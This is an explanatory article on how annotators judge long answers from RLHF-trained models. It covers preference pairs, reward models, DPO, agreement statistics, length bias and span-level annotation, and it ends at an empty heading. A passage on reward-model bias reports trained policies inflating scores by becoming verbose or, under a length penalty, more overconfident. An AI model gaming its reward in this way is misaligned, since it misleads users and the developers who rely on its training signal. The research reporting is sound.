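# Annotating long-form text from RLHF-trained models: coherence, consistency, toxicity and factuality

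## What happens to a judgment of a long answer in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. Before any such training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two models given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B names the president, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences.

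RLHF uses human judgment because nobody knows how to write a formula for a clear explanation or a considerate tone, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer. An annotator (or labeler) therefore usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The procedure is the same for a two-line reply and for a long-form answer, meaning one of several paragraphs or more, even though a long answer can be good in one place and bad in another. Researchers have therefore tried other annotations for long answers, such as marking single sentences or scoring different qualities separately. What these annotations could add depends on how training uses an ordinary choice between two answers.

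For example, an annotator might compare two 30-sentence answers to a prompt asking for the history of a town's bridge. Answer A has a false date in sentence 6 but is otherwise sound. In answer B, the bridge closes in 1962 in sentence 4 but carries traffic in 1970 in sentence 27, with no reopening in between. Sentence 15 of answer B also insults the townspeople. The annotator reads both answers in full and picks A.

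### From the choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using what was the standard recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers so that it would respond to requests at all. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on them overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Feeding in all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

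Training keeps only a preference pair from the annotator's work, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for which is better. In the bridge example, the label is "A over B". Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the answer is, and Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training still reduced the grade to a chosen answer and a rejected one.

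The pairs train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output one number for an answer, its reward r, in place of the next word. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 1.1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that annotators will pick A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, scores of 102.1 and 101.1 would give the same result, and a reward of 2.1 on its own doesn't show whether the answer is good.

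Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that its predictions match the annotators' choices, by reducing the total loss over all pairs. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. This calculation doesn't include the false date, the contradiction or the insult. If the reward model learns to penalise insults, it is because answers containing them were rejected in enough other pairs. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists some of what ends up in the one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and whatever the wording of the comparison encouraged the annotator to favour.

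### From the score to the model

The annotators' part is now over. In the last stage the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm in this early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It maximises

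average reward − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like that in its training pairs, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into producing one high-scoring answer repeatedly.

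A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a 30-sentence answer contains several hundred. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, a holistic reward, in which the last token receives the whole reward from the reward model and every earlier token receives zero. PPO then has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the reward. It does so with a second learned model that estimates, from a partly written answer, what reward is still to come. Wu and colleagues tested the alternative of a dense reward, which arrives at several points in the answer, for example after each sentence.

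### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues found that training can do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the objective above. For any given reward, the best policy under that objective has a known form: it multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

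r(answer) = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in their rewards, so the last term cancels. The reward can then be replaced by β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability, and the same loss as before trains the language model itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 4 and lowered that of B by 6. The difference between these changes is 10. Multiplying it by β gives 1, so the implied chance that an annotator prefers A is again 0.73.

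Each step of DPO pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder when the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. It applies one weight to the whole answer, so it pushes up the false date in sentence 6 of answer A with the same weight as the 29 sound sentences around it, and pushes down the sound sentences of answer B with the same weight as the insult. DPO is simpler than PPO, but it extracts no more information from the annotator's choice.

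The choice between DPO and PPO matters less for annotation than it may seem. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reports that several later comparisons found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but that developers still use it widely because it is easy to run. He also reports that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data.

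RLHF is now one of several training stages. The published recipe for Tülu 3, for example, uses about a million instructions with answers, then about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. A program can verify a sum or test code, but no comparable check exists for a history of a bridge. Training on long prose therefore still depends on judgments, although another language model now often makes them instead of a person.

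### What can be wrong with the answer

"Better" in a preference pair can refer to many qualities. Five of them matter most for long answers.

| Quality | What it asks | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | Do the parts connect, in an order a reader can use? | A paragraph about paint opens with "For this reason the council abolished the toll", and no reason has come before |
| Consistency | Does the text avoid contradicting itself? | Answer B: closed in 1962, open to traffic in 1970 |
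| Factuality | Are the statements true of the world? | Answer A: the false date in sentence 6 |
| Faithfulness | Do the source documents supplied with the prompt support the statements? | The user supplies an engineer's report that counts 12 piers, and the answer has 14 |
| Toxicity | Is there abusive, hateful or demeaning language, as the annotation guideline defines it? | Answer B: the insult in sentence 15 |

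Factuality and faithfulness are the easiest to mix up. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) separates them at the level of claims, which are short statements that can be checked one at a time. An answer fails its faithfulness criterion if the reference text does not support every claim. An answer fails its factual criterion only if a claim is untrue or contradicts the reference. For example, if the answer about the bridge correctly names the architect's home town, but the engineer's report never mentions it, that claim is factual but unfaithful. If the answer copies a wrong date from the report, that claim is faithful but false.

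Published work doesn't consistently follow these distinctions. Many papers use "hallucination" for some mixture of the two, and *HalluLens* (2025) criticises earlier surveys for conflating hallucination with factuality. *HAD* (2025) counts internal inconsistency as a kind of faithfulness error, so it would class answer B's two dates that way, although no source document is involved. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the lack of agreed categories as a serious obstacle to benchmarking. Two papers can therefore both report a "faithfulness" rate but have counted different things.

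The categories used by Wu and colleagues, which recur in later work, need the same care. They put incoherence in one class with irrelevance and repetition. Their class for incorrect or unverifiable facts relies on passages that the researchers supplied, so it covers faithfulness as the table defines it. Their "long-form" answers are also short. The human-written reference answers average about 65 words, a small fraction of the length of a 30-sentence history.

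Toxicity judgments depend heavily on who wrote the guideline. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. Wu and colleagues used no annotators in their toxicity experiment. They used the 0-to-1 score from Perspective, a classifier its developers had trained on millions of human-labelled examples. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers might answer "no" to the protected-class question for the insult to the townspeople, since residents of a town are not normally a protected class, but the insult could still score high on Perspective.

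### How far annotators agree

A label is of little use if a second annotator would have given a different one. The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way, but it overstates agreement when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 out of 100 sentences as wrong, and 5 of those sentences are the same. They agree on 5 wrong sentences and 85 right ones, so raw agreement is 90%, but they agree on only a third of the 15 sentences that at least one of them marked.

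Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the two would agree if each handed out the same number of marks at random. Both would mark a given sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the annotators actually cover:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

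A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends on how common the label is. If the same two people had each marked 50 sentences, 45 of them in common, raw agreement would still be 90%, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.80.

Raw agreement figures from different tasks are therefore hard to compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had labelers choose between two summaries, and the labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. Random choice would already give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.44. The annotators who shared 5 marks out of 10 had the same kappa, although their raw agreement was 90%. On the same assumption, the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues report among their training labelers gives a kappa of 0.45.

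### Measuring a model and training one

People label a model's answers either to evaluate the model, by finding out how good it is or where it fails, or to train it, and a type of label can suit one use but not the other. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to train the reward model. For evaluation, they collected preferences again on held-out prompts, along with a 1–7 score for overall quality and a set of yes-or-no labels that included hallucination, sexual content and denigration of a protected class.

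They also trained the model on judgments made under one set of priorities and evaluated it under another. When a user asked for something harmful, labelers producing training data were to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, labelers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

Training also requires tens of thousands of labels or more, preferably on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, since Lambert reports that preference data works better when it matches the way the model writes. Each label must end up as a number or a pair. An evaluator who highlights sentence 27 of answer B and writes "contradicts sentence 4" has recorded what a developer would want to know, but the pipeline described above cannot take such highlights as input. They are called spans, and are one kind of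 passage-level annotation, which attaches a label to part of an answer. Lambert lists span labels and written critiques among the alternatives to pairwise choice, and notes that they carry a richer signal but are harder to collect and little used in practice.

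## Why do preferences between long answers make weak evidence?

### How much one choice can record

Such labels carry more information than a choice between two answers, and information theory gives a rough idea of how much more. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes were equally likely. Picking A or B therefore gives at most 1 bit, however long the answers are. An annotator comparing the two histories of the bridge reads 60 sentences to make that one choice.

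Suppose the annotator instead goes through one history sentence by sentence and answers three yes-or-no questions about each sentence: whether it is false, whether it contradicts something earlier and whether it is abusive. That makes 90 labels, which carry up to 90 bits. The realistic figure is lower, because most sentences are fine and an expected label tells the developer little. If each kind of error has a 5% chance of occurring in a sentence, one label carries

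−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

and 90 independent labels carry about 26 bits. Errors also tend to come together (a false opening date may lead to a false age in the next sentence), which lowers the total further.

A choice between two answers also carries less than its maximum of one bit. Suppose one answer really is better and each annotator identifies it 84% of the time. Two annotators then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases, close to the rate among InstructGPT's training labelers, and a single choice carries only about 0.37 bits about which answer is better. Ranking several answers at once helps, but many of the resulting pairs follow from the others, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry at most 18.5 bits. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairing, the usual practice, often produces redundant or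 uninformative comparisons. A method that paired answers as in a Swiss tournament, and favoured the comparisons likely to be most informative, did better than random pairing with substantially fewer annotations.

Bits are only an upper bound on usefulness, though. Ninety coin flips also carry 90 bits, and none of them would improve a model. The choice also reflects whether the annotator thinks an insult is worse than a false date, which the 90 labels leave out. A developer with a full set of sentence labels still has to decide how to weigh them. Because a training set contains tens of thousands of choices, a quality that matters in most pairs will show up even if each pair provides little information.

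Comparisons also don't record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to the other. As a result, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), training on them favours models with good median performance over models with good average performance. For example, a model would win 90% of its comparisons if it wrote a slightly livelier history than its rival for nine bridges out of ten and invented a fatal collapse for the tenth.

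### Which sentence earned the score?

An annotator who labels a pair "A over B" is choosing between two texts that differ in nearly every sentence. The annotator may have rejected B for an insult or a contradiction, or may just have liked A's opening. In reinforcement learning, tracing an outcome back to the steps that caused it is called credit assignment. A reward model trained on choices can only learn to do this from many pairs, and it needs more of them as the answers get longer.

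Suppose annotators pick the answer with the higher total quality, an insult lowers that total by 1 point, and each ordinary sentence adds a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. Between two 3-sentence answers, one of which contains an insult, the insulting answer loses 79% of the time. Between two 30-sentence answers, it loses only 60% of the time, because variation in the other sentences outweighs the insult more often. Showing that insults have any effect therefore takes about eight times as many pairs with the longer answers as with the shorter ones. Real annotators don't just add up sentences, and many would reject an answer over one insult whatever its length. The calculation is probably closer to what happens with milder faults, such as one wrong date.

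The same problem returns when the reward model's score is used to train the policy, because the whole answer gets a single score, including any insult in it. Over many sampled answers, the policy should still learn to avoid insults, but only if the reward model has learned to penalise them. One holistic reward model, covered in the section on training, correctly predicted only 57.2% of choices between long-form answers, where guessing gives 50%.

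### Why people who see the same faults disagree

Annotators would still disagree sometimes even if they read more carefully. Suppose a historian deducts 4 points for the false date in answer A, 2 for the contradiction in answer B and 1 for the insult in B. A loses 4 points and B loses 3, so the historian picks B. A resident of the town deducts 2 points for the date, 2 for the contradiction and 4 for the insult. A loses 2 points and B loses 6, so the resident picks A. Both would highlight the same passages, but they weigh the errors differently. If annotators split evenly between these views, the Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal rewards, as it would if the answers were equally good in every respect.

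Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, examined how often this happens. They hired 13 experts in seven fields through a freelancing site and showed them 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. GPT-3 had written one of the two answers in 75 pairs, and people had written both in the other 65. The experts picked the better answer and explained their choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers collected 260 judgments for $845. The answers were short compared with a 30-sentence history, averaging 93 words for GPT-3 and 108 for people.

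Xu and colleagues measured agreement in the four fields that had more than one expert. They used Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators.

| Field | Experts | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 3 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry, law, technology | 1 each | – |

Most of these values are a little higher than the 0.44 and 0.45 for labelers who compared summaries and InstructGPT outputs, so the study doesn't show that longer answers reduce agreement. But two experts who judged the same pair still disagreed about one time in five, even though they spent a quarter of an hour or more on each question.

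The experts' explanations suggest why. One physics question asked how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One expert rejected that answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, while the other preferred it because the ocean made the explanation easy to picture. We can't tell from the published extracts whether the second expert missed the flaw or thought it unimportant, and we couldn't tell from a preference label either.

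Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers, who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web searches. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, but crowdworkers gave more weight than experts to conciseness and specific detail. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged answers to different questions and the experts wrote much longer explanations (174 words on average, against 46), which gave them room to mention more factors.

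Xu and colleagues then tested whether automatic metrics could predict people's choices. They used 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, most of them from earlier studies, and smaller sets of judgments about single aspects. No metric predicted overall preference reliably. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, matched 69% of the WebGPT annotators' judgments of faithfulness, but only 50% to 54% of their overall preferences. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the sentences of an answer repeat one another, matched 59% to 64% of coherence judgments. Neither result is strong. A model they trained only on overall choices matched 65% of the same faithfulness judgments, and with 149 pairs, QAFactEval's 4-point lead could easily be chance.

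Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score for a long answer isn't meaningful and that evaluators should judge aspects such as completeness separately. Their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, since their experts agreed on four pairs in five. *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024) recommends pairwise choices because assessors agree on them more, and cites several earlier studies in support. But it warns that unless one answer in the pair is known to be good, an assessor may be choosing between two bad ones, which produces "nothing but noise".

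### How reward models learn to favour length

In Xu and colleagues' study, simply picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, and only a fine-tuned GPT-3 did better, at 69%. But when WebGPT's annotators compared human answers with model answers, they judged the shorter one more coherent 62% of the time.

Annotators have some reason to prefer longer answers, which often contain more of what the reader asked for. But the reward model is trained on which answer they chose, not why they chose it. It can learn to favor long answers much more easily than it can learn to spot false dates, and favoring length alone is enough to predict many choices correctly. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward model's scores by making answers longer, whether or not the extra text adds anything.

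*A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of length bias in RLHF. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results together with later work on DPO, reporting that learned rewards rise with length and that the models trained on them become verbose. The effect has persisted. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and the score from a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. The best correction it tested lowered this to 0.468, which reduced the shared variance from 28% to 22%. It is hard to say how far the correlation should fall, since some longer answers are better.

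In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by holding correctness fixed. They generated three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded correct one. The concise solutions averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or padded.

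None of the five reward models tested did so. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct solution was concise but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues could reduce both biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p that represents verbosity. For each new answer they replaced the activation h with

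h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and then computed the reward as usual. The gap between padded and concise solutions shrank, and accuracy on the concise ones held up. These were mathematics solutions of a few hundred words, though, and an essay has no equivalent of a padded solution that is guaranteed to be correct.

A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length, using

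reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, for example, 100 extra tokens lower the score by 4 points. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty. The researchers argue that expressing confidence was the next easiest way to raise the score once longer answers were penalized.

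They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models and preference training, and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than replaced it with another. Such methods are usually tested on a fixed set of answers, but a substitute bias appears in the new answers that the trained policy writes. In September 2026 researchers were still building tests for the original problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduced a set of real comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer.

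### Testing reward models on long answers

Most tests of reward models use answers no longer than a few hundred tokens. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built one with much longer answers, *Long-form RewardBench*. It has five subsets: general questions, questions with retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. They collected prompts from existing datasets, had more than 15 models answer them, and discarded answers under 200 tokens.

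For every subset except mathematics, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. The researchers picked one answer and three lower-scoring ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the first was clearly better than each of the others. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks that answer first, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In mathematics, each item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, so random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

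Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that outputs a single number, had the best overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which judged the answers by writing text, scored 74.6% and 74.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that current reward models are significantly worse on long answers.

Their results give this limited support. They compare each model's long-form score with its score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark with mostly shorter answers. The top model scored 74.9% on both, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the long answers. Across all 22 models, the average long-form score is only about 1.5 points lower. The gap is far larger against the original RewardBench, where many of the same models score around 90%, but that benchmark is easier. The prompts also differ between the benchmarks, so the 1.5-point difference can't be attributed to length.

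The labels also have problems, because people made none of them. They can depend heavily on the labelling procedure, which started from GPT-4o's scores. When GPT-4o was asked to pick the best of the four answers directly, it chose the labelled one only 47% to 60% of the time outside mathematics. Prompted judges have further biases, which the section on grading by language models covers. The preferred answers are also longer on average in every subset.

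| Subset | Preferred answers (tokens) | Rejected answers (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 1,463 | 1,013 |
| Questions with documents | 995 | 640 |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Mathematics | 6,182 | 5,878 |

Huang and colleagues reply that detail is part of what makes a long answer good. That is reasonable, but it means a reward model with a length bias could score well here just by preferring longer answers.

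Their second test controls for length and is more informative. For each of 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two versions of each answer, inserting a false or harmful passage in one and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the other. They tested more positions in longer answers. If they tested one position in the shortest answers and eight in the longest, there would be 36 combinations of length and position. Across 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that matches the total of 7,200 pairs and suggests one error per pair.

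GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse as answers got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. The other model was an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that outputs a numerical score. It was less sensitive to length but detected errors best near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned to focus on the later part of its input because the two texts in a training pair share the same prompt and differ only after it. They did not test this explanation.

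If this pattern is general, a reward model may score an answer differently depending on where its worst sentence falls. But the test covered only two models, both from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The inserted errors were also ones that a reader could spot in a single passage. To catch a contradiction like the one between sentences 4 and 27 of answer B, a reward model must connect two distant passages, which is presumably harder.

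### Long inputs are a separate problem

The long text in two similarly named studies is mostly what the user supplies, so the studies are not evidence about long answers, despite their names. In the bridge example, the long text would be the engineer's report rather than the history.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models compare answers based on up to 128,000 tokens of source material. In a preliminary test of four models that write out their judgments, most did well with less than 1,000 tokens of material, but at 4,000 tokens all of them scored below 50%, the rate for guessing between two answers. They may still have been able to tell which answer was better. On the full benchmark, some models scored 0% at longer lengths, far below chance, and Tang and colleagues attribute many of the low scores to replies that ignored the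 required format. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9% at 4,000 tokens on the full benchmark, so not every model does badly at that length.

In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied answers to questions about web pages, restaurant descriptions generated from structured data, and summaries of news articles. They call this long-form generation, but the answers to the web questions, for example, are only a few sentences long. OpenAI's o3 model compared each pair of answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for the web questions, attribution to sources, then gave an overall preference. On 300 of the pairs, the majority view of three annotators with journalism training matched o3's choice 81% of the time.

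Eight existing reward models agreed with o3 on 73% to 78% of the test pairs, although they scored about 89% to 94% on the original RewardBench. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 33,000 of o3's preferences agreed on 85.9%. Part of that improvement must come from learning preferences specific to o3, because o3 also labelled the test pairs. The new reward model agreed with o3 more often than the human annotators did, although the human figure comes from a smaller sample.

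## What can be marked inside a long answer, and what does marking cost?

Suppose sentence 6 of answer A reads "The bridge opened in 1887 and replaced a ferry", but the bridge opened in 1878. An annotator who notices the error could highlight the year, label the whole sentence false or correct the error. Each choice gives a developer different data.

### Five formats applied to the bridge

| Format | What the annotator records | What gets lost |
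| --- | --- | --- |
| Error spans with a category | A: "1887", false. B: the insult, toxic; the 1970 traffic, contradictory | Whether the annotator checked the unmarked text |
| Yes/no labels for every sentence | A: sentence 6 false, the other 29 fine. B: sentence 15 abusive, sentence 27 contradictory | Which half of sentence 6 is wrong |
| Liked and disliked spans with reasons | The same faults as disliked spans, plus a liked passage about the ferry | Faults and merits the annotator didn't think worth a highlight |
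| Errors with a severity | A: one major error. B: one major and one minor error | Anything good about either answer |
| Direct edits | A: 1887 becomes 1878. B: the insult goes, and the two dates now agree | Why the annotator changed the text |

The contradiction is hard to mark in most of these formats because it involves two passages and a label usually attaches to only one. An annotator who highlights sentence 27 has to add a comment pointing back to sentence 4.

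Severity ratings come from machine translation, where evaluators use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The annotator gives each error a category and a severity, and fixed weights convert these into points. If a major error deducts 5 points and a minor one deducts 1, answer A loses 5 points and answer B loses 6. If the guideline counts every insult as major, B loses 10. The historian and the resident who weighed the same faults differently would now produce the same scores because whoever wrote the guideline chose the weights, though the resident may still think those weights are wrong. Longer texts also contain more errors, so evaluators have to divide the points by length before comparing answers of different lengths.

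A direct edit shows what the annotator wanted the text to say, but it shows less clearly what was wrong. To repair the contradiction, the annotator could change 1962, change 1970 or add a sentence about a reopening, and the edited text doesn't show whether the annotator looked up the facts or guessed. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, argue that editing puts a high cognitive load on people and scales poorly.

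The researchers' own annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. To write the list, the researchers had three annotators mark 100 answers and explain each mark in their own words, then sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The dislikes include false statements, offensive wording and needless repetition, but not self-contradiction, so an annotator marking sentence 27 of answer B would have to pick "Other" and write an explanation, or tick a vaguer reason such as confusing writing. All the answers in the pilot drew on a single supplied document, and the researchers expect that other tasks, such as tutoring or giving advice, would need other lists.

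### Spans or sentences?

Two annotators who both object to the insult in answer B may agree on the sentence but highlight different spans, with one marking two words and the other marking the whole sentence.

Wu and colleagues recruited 15 crowdworkers to build QA-FEEDBACK, the dataset behind their question-answering experiment, after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task. The workers marked errors in one model answer per question. Two workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries, so the researchers converted the marks into labels on fixed units of text, with a different unit size for each kind of error. They measured agreement on 300 answers that two workers had marked.

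| Error | Unit | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 0.8 or lower |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues report only raw agreement, so the kappas are estimates, which assume errors were as common in these 300 answers as in the full dataset. The sentence figure is an upper limit because the published counts leave out some sentences without factual errors. Even so, all three are probably higher than the 0.44 and 0.45 for overall choices in the summarization and InstructGPT studies. Wu and colleagues also found higher agreement on their error labels than on pairwise choices, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions. But the workers had an easier job than someone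 checking a 30-sentence history, because the answers were short and the source passages and a human-written answer were on the screen.

Under the annotation rules, workers looked for factual errors only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a sentence that was both off-topic and false counted only as off-topic. Factual errors make up 24% of the marked spans, which probably understates how common they were. Incoherence accounted for only about 1% of the errors.

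A second dataset, HaluQuestQA, shows why no single unit fits every error. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) let annotators highlight any amount of text. On average across error types, about 35% of the marks covered less than a sentence, 40% covered a sentence and 25% covered several. Sentence labels would be too coarse for the shortest marks and would split the longest. Researchers can turn spans into sentence labels, as Wu and colleagues did, but can't recover a span from a sentence label, which is a reason to collect spans even when their boundaries are unreliable. With spans, however, an unmarked sentence may be one that nobody checked, whereas a yes/no label requires a decision.

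### Marking what an answer leaves out

If answer A never mentions the flood that destroyed an earlier bridge on the site, annotators have no passage to highlight. For such omissions, Wu and colleagues had workers label the whole answer incomplete and then highlight the missing information in the source passages. The workers found 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the source sentences they highlighted, 31% contained part of the actual answer, 42% contained major supporting information and 27% contained minor supporting information. This method needs source documents, and a user who asks for a history of a bridge may not supply any.

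Sachdeva and colleagues, who had no source documents, took 698 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and paired the highest-voted human answer to each with one from GPT-4. The answers averaged about 100 words. Three annotators in each of seven fields marked five types of error: misconceptions in the question, false statements, irrelevance, incompleteness, and unhelpful references (including examples and analogies). The researchers call the annotators experts, though they were aged 22 to 32 and needed only an undergraduate or graduate degree in the field. The annotators made about 1,800 marks and justified each in writing.

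Human and GPT-4 answers both scored well on factuality and relevance but were weaker on completeness and references, and GPT-4 sometimes invented web links. The completeness result needs some caution because the score is the share of sentences without a marked error. Annotators recorded an omission by either highlighting a passage that gave too little detail or labelling the entire answer, so the score depends partly on how much text they chose to mark for each omission.

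The same difficulty arose again when the researchers converted the marks into sentence labels to train a model. If an annotator had labelled a whole answer incomplete, the researchers copied that label to every sentence. One answer about mortgages left out the drawbacks of borrowing and of paying cash, so all eight of its sentences were labelled incomplete, including those with nothing wrong in them.

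### How far the annotators agreed

Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on which answer was better overall, not on the spans. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Field | Alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Law | 0.59 |
| Technology | 0.53 |
| History | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.36 |
| Economics | 0.31 |
| Chemistry | 0.20 |
| Physics | 0.01 |

The average agreement is 0.36. Taken at face value, the physicists agreed no more often than chance. But only about 15% of the questions, or around 15 per field, went to more than one annotator, so the differences between fields may be mostly noise. The two physicists in Xu and colleagues' study reached 0.50.

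CH-Wang and colleagues compared the spans that different annotators marked. Their dataset contains 277 answers by Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. Four annotators marked the same 100 items. Their kappa was 0.47 for choosing the better answer, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

The low agreement is less serious than it sounds. The highlights total about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 words each, so two annotators could object to the same paragraph but start or stop their highlights in different places. The instructions also didn't ask annotators to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted a colleague's complaint about it. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about what different people notice. But they tested only exact matches, and their annotators might have agreed much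 more about which sentences were bad, as Wu and colleagues' workers did.

### Do smaller units make ratings more consistent?

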